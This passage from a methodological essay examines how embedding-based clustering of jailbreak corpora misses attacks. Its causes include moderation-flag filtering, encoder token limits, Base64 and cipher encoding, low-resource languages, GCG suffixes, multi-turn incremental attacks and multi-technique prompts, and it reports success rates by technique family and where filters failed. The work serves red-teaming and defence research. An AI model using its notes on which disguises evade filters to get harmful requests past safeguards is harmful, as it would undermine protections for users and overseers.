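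## What clustering misses

A corpus may lack important kinds of attack even if its clusters stay the same under every change of seed, settings and encoder. Other attacks are in the corpus but hard to find, because the encoder truncated the text or represented it poorly, or because the algorithm grouped it with something else.

### Attacks that never enter the corpus

Anthropic's crowdworkers contributed no role-play attacks, and WildTeaming took chat-log prompts only from conversations that a moderation tool had flagged. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive program that uses the same tool to help find jailbreaks in the same two chat logs. Users first filter a log, and one researcher who tried the program selected flagged English conversations with GPT-4, which reduced a log of a million conversations to 399.

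Another researcher searched for attacks that had worked after an initial refusal. The filter required a first reply of at most 512 characters containing "sorry", "cannot", "AI" or "language model", followed by at least one reply that the moderation tool had flagged. It found 503 conversations, but would have missed any in which the initial refusal was longer or used none of those terms.

Moderation flags probably miss many successful jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool as an extra safeguard, it lowered the jailbreak success rate by only 0.091. The average rate for GPT-3.5 was 0.685, so that would mean the tool caught about 13% of successful attempts. The figure is low partly because the tool is designed to detect categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, while the test also covered legal advice and political lobbying. A corpus built from the tool's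 flags would leave out the same kinds of prompts.

JailbreakHub also has gaps. Shen and colleagues found Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 with the most members, so they could not have found small or unlisted ones. They extracted prompts by looking for the standard formats people use to share them, so they could have missed jailbreaks explained in ordinary comments. Some Discord users also asked others not to post their prompts on public sites.

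Clustering misses attacks that a filter has already removed, but reviewing a random sample of what the filter removed would give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose a log has a million unflagged conversations and a reviewer finds two jailbreaks in a random sample of 1,000. The best estimate is 2,000 missed jailbreaks, with a 95% range of about 240 to 7,200.

### Prompts longer than the encoder's limit

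Many sentence encoders process only the beginning of a long text. Shen and colleagues mapped JailbreakHub's prompts with one of these, all-MiniLM-L12-v2. The model's configuration file sets a limit of 128 tokens, or about 90 English words, and the software drops the rest without warning, according to *all-MiniLM-L12-v2*, a guide by the software vendor Mixpeek. The model's documentation, as reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, gives a limit of 256 tokens but adds that the developers trained the model on at most 128.

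JailbreakHub's jailbreaks average 555 tokens. *JailbreakRadar* reports a higher average for the human-written jailbreaks it tested. The table shows how much of a text of average length fits within three limits. The third, 384 tokens, is the limit that Pinecone, a database company, lists for all-mpnet-base-v2, another encoder common in these studies. The shares are approximate because encoders split text into tokens differently.

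| Text | Average tokens | Fits in 128 | Fits in 256 | Fits in 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub jailbreaks | 555 | 23% | 46% | 69% |
| Human-written jailbreaks in *JailbreakRadar* | 677 | 19% | 38% | 57% |
| The shortest of these | 383 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 38 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain harmful questions | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The limit therefore affects some families much more than others. An encoder processes all of a translated request but only the opening of a typical persona prompt, so if the harmful question comes at the end, the embedding contains nothing about it.

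This may have affected the map of JailbreakHub, on which most jailbreaks lay near ordinary role-play prompts. Both kinds of prompt often open by describing a character, and a jailbreak's instructions never to refuse may come later. With the default settings, the encoder would have missed those instructions in many prompts. The one cluster that stood apart consisted of prompts with a distinctive opening. Shen and colleagues found their 131 groups by edit distance, which avoids this problem because it compares whole texts.

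Newer embedding models accept thousands of tokens, enough for almost any single jailbreak. *Pretrained Models*, the guide to the models in the widely used Sentence Transformers library, now opens with one of them, Qwen3-Embedding. Raising the input limit on an older model is less satisfactory. The architecture of all-MiniLM-L12-v2 allows 512 tokens, but it would then be processing texts much longer than those it was trained on.

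An embedding model that accepts long inputs still produces one vector per text. In a 677-token jailbreak, a 15-token question makes up about 2% of the tokens, so the embedding may barely reflect the question even though the model processes the whole text. That could suit an analyst who wants to group techniques, but it is a problem for one who wants to know what people asked for.

Studies should report the share of prompts that exceeded the embedding model's input limit. A simple check is to embed the last 128 tokens of each long prompt as well as the first 128, and see whether the clusters change.

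### Encoded text

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that uses embeddings to detect harmful prompts. It caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, and all 100 once a program had decoded them. The filter is a trained classifier, so its results don't carry over directly to clustering. But the paper describes the undecoded prompts as similar to harmless text in the embedding space, which suggests clustering could easily group the two together.

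Decoding a prompt before embedding it removes the evidence that the attacker encoded it, which is a problem for anyone studying techniques. The decoded prompt then clusters with plain requests on the same topic. Ahmed and colleagues add a marker word to decoded text, but one word may hardly change the embedding, so a separate label for each item would be more reliable.

An analyst first has to find the encoded items. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by counting characters per token. Tokenizers have single tokens for common words and word parts, so they break encoded text into many short fragments. In one example, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), and the same passage in a simple letter-shifting cipher took 294 (2.1 characters per token). For this tokenizer, the best threshold for separating encoded text from ordinary text was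 2.92 characters per token.

In a test on about 120,000 prompts, the method was over 99% accurate for every combination of five encodings and four tokenizers. It can also find an encoded passage inside ordinary prose by sliding a five-token window along the text. Chinese and Arabic text can look encoded to the method, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with an older tokenizer to identify such scripts. The method would not detect code words or euphemisms, because they are made of ordinary words.

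The example also shows that encoding a prompt makes the length limit more restrictive. If an encoder with a 128-token limit tokenized the text the same way, the whole English passage would fit, but less than half of the enciphered one would.

### Other languages and unreadable strings

all-MiniLM-L12-v2 is an English-only model, so it has no reliable way to place an attack in Zulu near its English equivalent. Multilingual encoders address this by learning to give the same text similar embeddings in different languages. Sentence Transformers lists a set of models trained this way on more than 50 languages, including Italian, Arabic and Hindi but not Zulu or Bengali. Another model, LaBSE, covers 109 languages and finds translations well, but it is less good at judging how similar two texts are when neither is a translation of the other.

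Attackers have a reason to choose languages that are rare in training data, because safety filters tend to work less well in them. Embedding models are probably weakest in those languages too. An encoder that handled them perfectly would put a translated attack next to the original, so the clusters would not show that the attacker had used translation. As with decoding, the analyst would need to record the language separately.

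Measurements are scarce. The test set for *Reflex-Guard* included 800 prompts derived from 315 harmful questions in Bengali, but the main results don't include a separate score for them, and the paper treats multilingual evasion as out of scope.

The unreadable strings that GCG attacks add to plain requests cause a different problem. Ahmed and colleagues' filter caught all 60 of its GCG-style prompts, with an average harm score of 0.79 out of 1, and they attribute this to the plain request dominating the embedding. In a clustering, such attacks would probably join undisguised requests on the same topic, leaving no sign of the technique. (The paper describes these prompts as having "token noise", so some may only imitate real GCG strings.)

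The same filter did worst on readable disguises. At its normal threshold of 0.25, it missed all 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a request inside harmless-looking text such as a research question. Ahmed and colleagues report that a much lower threshold caught all 60 without any false alarms, because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which about 5% of the prompts flagged at 0.25 were harmless. Even so, the missed attacks suggest that a cluster of research questions may contain some disguised requests.

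### One turn in a long conversation

JailbreakHunter joins all of a user's messages in a conversation and embeds the combined text with all-mpnet-base-v2, which has a 384-token limit. If the first message is a jailbreak of average length for JailbreakHub, it fills that limit, and the embedding leaves out the second message.

Many encoders average their token vectors, as Ganguli and colleagues did for Anthropic's map, and this can hide a message even when the encoder reads everything. Suppose a customer sends the bookshop's chatbot ten messages of equal length, nine about opening hours and one that gets it to reveal the novel's ending. If the nine ordinary messages each have the vector (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1), the average is (0.9, 0.1). In general, when one of $n$ messages is at right angles to the rest, the similarity between the whole conversation and an entirely ordinary one is

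$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{(n-1)^2+1}}$$

For ten messages this is 0.994, so the conversation would cluster with harmless questions about opening hours. For two messages it is 0.71. Real encoders process the messages together, so this calculation doesn't apply to them exactly, but one short message will usually have less influence as the conversation grows.

Embedding each message separately avoids this. In JailbreakHunter, a user can open a conversation from the map and see a row for each turn. The row shows whether the moderation tool flagged the message or the reply, and how similar the message is to the closest of 666 known jailbreaks. In one case, a researcher traced a run of flagged replies that began in the sixth turn to a message in the second turn that had set up a sexual story.

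Some attacks have no single decisive message. In incremental poisoning, the attacker moves towards the harmful request in small steps. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports that students who used only this technique succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, a high rate for that study. Each step may look harmless, and averaging embeddings over the conversation discards the order of the steps. It would be better to have a language model describe how each conversation develops and then cluster the descriptions.

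### Rare attacks and noise points

If a group of unusual attacks is smaller than HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN labels it as noise or merges it into a larger cluster. k-means usually reduces the total distance more by splitting a large, loose cluster than by giving ten odd prompts their own centre, so those ten end up grouped with prompts they have little in common with.

Small groups are common in this kind of data. About 91% of JailbreakHub's groups have fewer than nine prompts, so a minimum cluster size of 15 would exclude all of them. On average, these small groups came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while the large groups came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days. Popular jailbreaks also start out rare, so a high minimum delays their discovery. Some of JailbreakHub's most effective prompts came from outside the large groups.

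Noise points made up 29% of Anthropic's transcripts in the BERTopic study and as many as 81% of the templates that Damianakis and Psounis clustered, yet researchers seldom examine them. An attack may count as noise because it uses a rare technique, expresses a common one in unusual words, or falls between two clusters.

Reading a random sample helps find attacks that clustering misses, but only if they are fairly common. Suppose the 11,365 noise points in Anthropic's data include 50 attacks of an unnoticed kind. A random sample of 200 noise points would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. If there were only ten, the chance would be 16%. A reviewer could improve the odds by reading the most successful attacks among the noise points first, or by clustering the noise again with a smaller minimum cluster size.

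### Several techniques in one attack

Assigning each attack to a single cluster can leave out other techniques it uses. *Guarding the Guardrails* labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations by hand, and most conversations received several labels. The attacks targeted Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and 185 succeeded.

| Family | Conversations | Successful | Success rate |
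|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means misleading the model within the conversation, for example with false facts or gradual steps. "Automatic attacks" are triggers that search programs found in earlier research.

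The counts add up to 2,457, far more than the number of conversations. The 1,254 conversations that use at least one technique have 2,347 family labels, an average of 1.9 each, and the other 110 use none. Even a perfect clustering that assigned each of the 1,254 to one family would lose 1,093 of those labels, or 47%.

Combining families doesn't seem to have helped in itself, since successful attacks that used a technique averaged 1.8 families, slightly fewer than attacks overall. Particular combinations may still matter. Attacks that combined prefix injection (which includes telling the model how to begin its reply) with objective juxtaposition (pairing a legitimate goal with a harmful one) succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. DAN prompts, which combine fiction with conflicting goals, succeeded in 7 of 22. Both samples are small, but clustering that allowed only one family per attack could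 not have identified either combination.

Soft assignment is one possible remedy. Instead of choosing one cluster, the algorithm gives each item a degree of membership in all of them. A Gaussian mixture model, for example, computes the membership of item $x$ in cluster $c$ as

$$r_c(x)=\frac{\pi_c\,p_c(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x)}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the cluster's share of the data and $p_c(x)$ is how densely the cluster's distribution covers the point where $x$ lies.

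A prompt's memberships under soft assignment always add up to 1, so they only show how well it fits each cluster relative to the others. Suppose a role-play cluster and a coded-language cluster are equally large. A prompt with a density of 0.4 in both gets memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, but so does a prompt with a density of 0.001 in both. The first may combine the two techniques, while the second resembles neither. An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking the densities as well as the memberships. Soft assignment also can't separate techniques that the embedding doesn't distinguish.

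WildTeaming dealt with the problem more directly by separating the techniques before clustering, but this approach depends on a model recognising them. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested GPT-5 on 91 successful attacks by asking which techniques were likely to make the target comply in its next reply. GPT-5 found, on average, only 22% of the technique families that people had labelled, or 26% when it was given the taxonomy. A language model did far better at labelling prompt-injection templates for Damianakis and Psounis, so the difficulty probably depends on the material and on how researchers ask the question.

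### Size, success and danger

A large cluster shows that people often tried or copied an approach. In the table above, conflicting goals is the second most common family, but five of the other eight categories had higher success rates. A family's overall success rate can also hide an effective technique. Prefix injection, a conflicting-goals technique, succeeded 31% of the time when students combined it with other techniques, compared with 12% for the whole family.

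These success rates partly depend on which tasks the students were attempting. One of the nine tasks, getting the model to break arbitrary rules, succeeded 48% of the time, which raises the rate for any technique that students often used for that task. The rates are also a poor measure of danger, because making a chatbot reveal a secret word counts the same as getting instructions for hurting someone.

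JailbreakHunter colours regions of its map by success rate, which is more useful than size alone, but the rates can mislead. The program counts a conversation as a successful attack if the moderation tool flagged any of the model's replies. In one region, 25 of 28 conversations (89%) met that condition, but the researcher had already filtered the log for flagged conversations, so the 28 didn't include attempts that drew no flag at all. The true success rate could be much lower. The program also gives a region with no conversations a rate of zero, so an untested region looks the same as one where every attack failed.

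### Clustering as a guide to reading

Someone who uses clustering could reply that most of these criticisms set too high a standard. People can use clusters to decide what to read without relying on them to prove that a corpus covers every kind of attack, and a mixed cluster can still lead a reader to an important prompt.

JailbreakHunter provides some support for this. All nine researchers who tried it found jailbreaks during their interviews, and eight agreed that it made them easy to find. One found a type of prompt that was missing from the program's 666 known jailbreaks, although an earlier paper had described it. Another noticed that some users had sent the same prompt again after a refusal and got an answer the second time. The researcher found those conversations through the map but had to read them to see the repetition.

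The evaluation had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the researchers would have found as much with a keyword search or by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. It also didn't measure what they missed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't catch every subtle jailbreak, and they leave the final judgement to people.

The reply is less convincing when readers use the clusters to decide what to ignore. If a team reads only ten prompts from each cluster, it will never see the noise points and will probably miss a rare attack inside a large cluster. The team should set aside some reading time for noise points, random prompts from the largest clusters, and the ends of prompts that exceeded the encoder's limit.

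Teams that do need to measure coverage can use methods designed for it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start with a small set of harmful prompts and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which a model's internal activations vary across them. They then score each test prompt $x$ on each direction $v_j$:

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation for the prompt and $\mu_0$ is the average activation for the starting set. Coverage depends on which directions, and which combinations of them, the test prompts activate. Wei and colleagues designed the measure so that near-copies and harmless prompts add little to it, whereas either could make a cluster larger. But the directions come from harmful prompts that the researchers already had. An attack that works in an unfamiliar way may not activate any of them, in which case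 a test set could omit it without losing any coverage.
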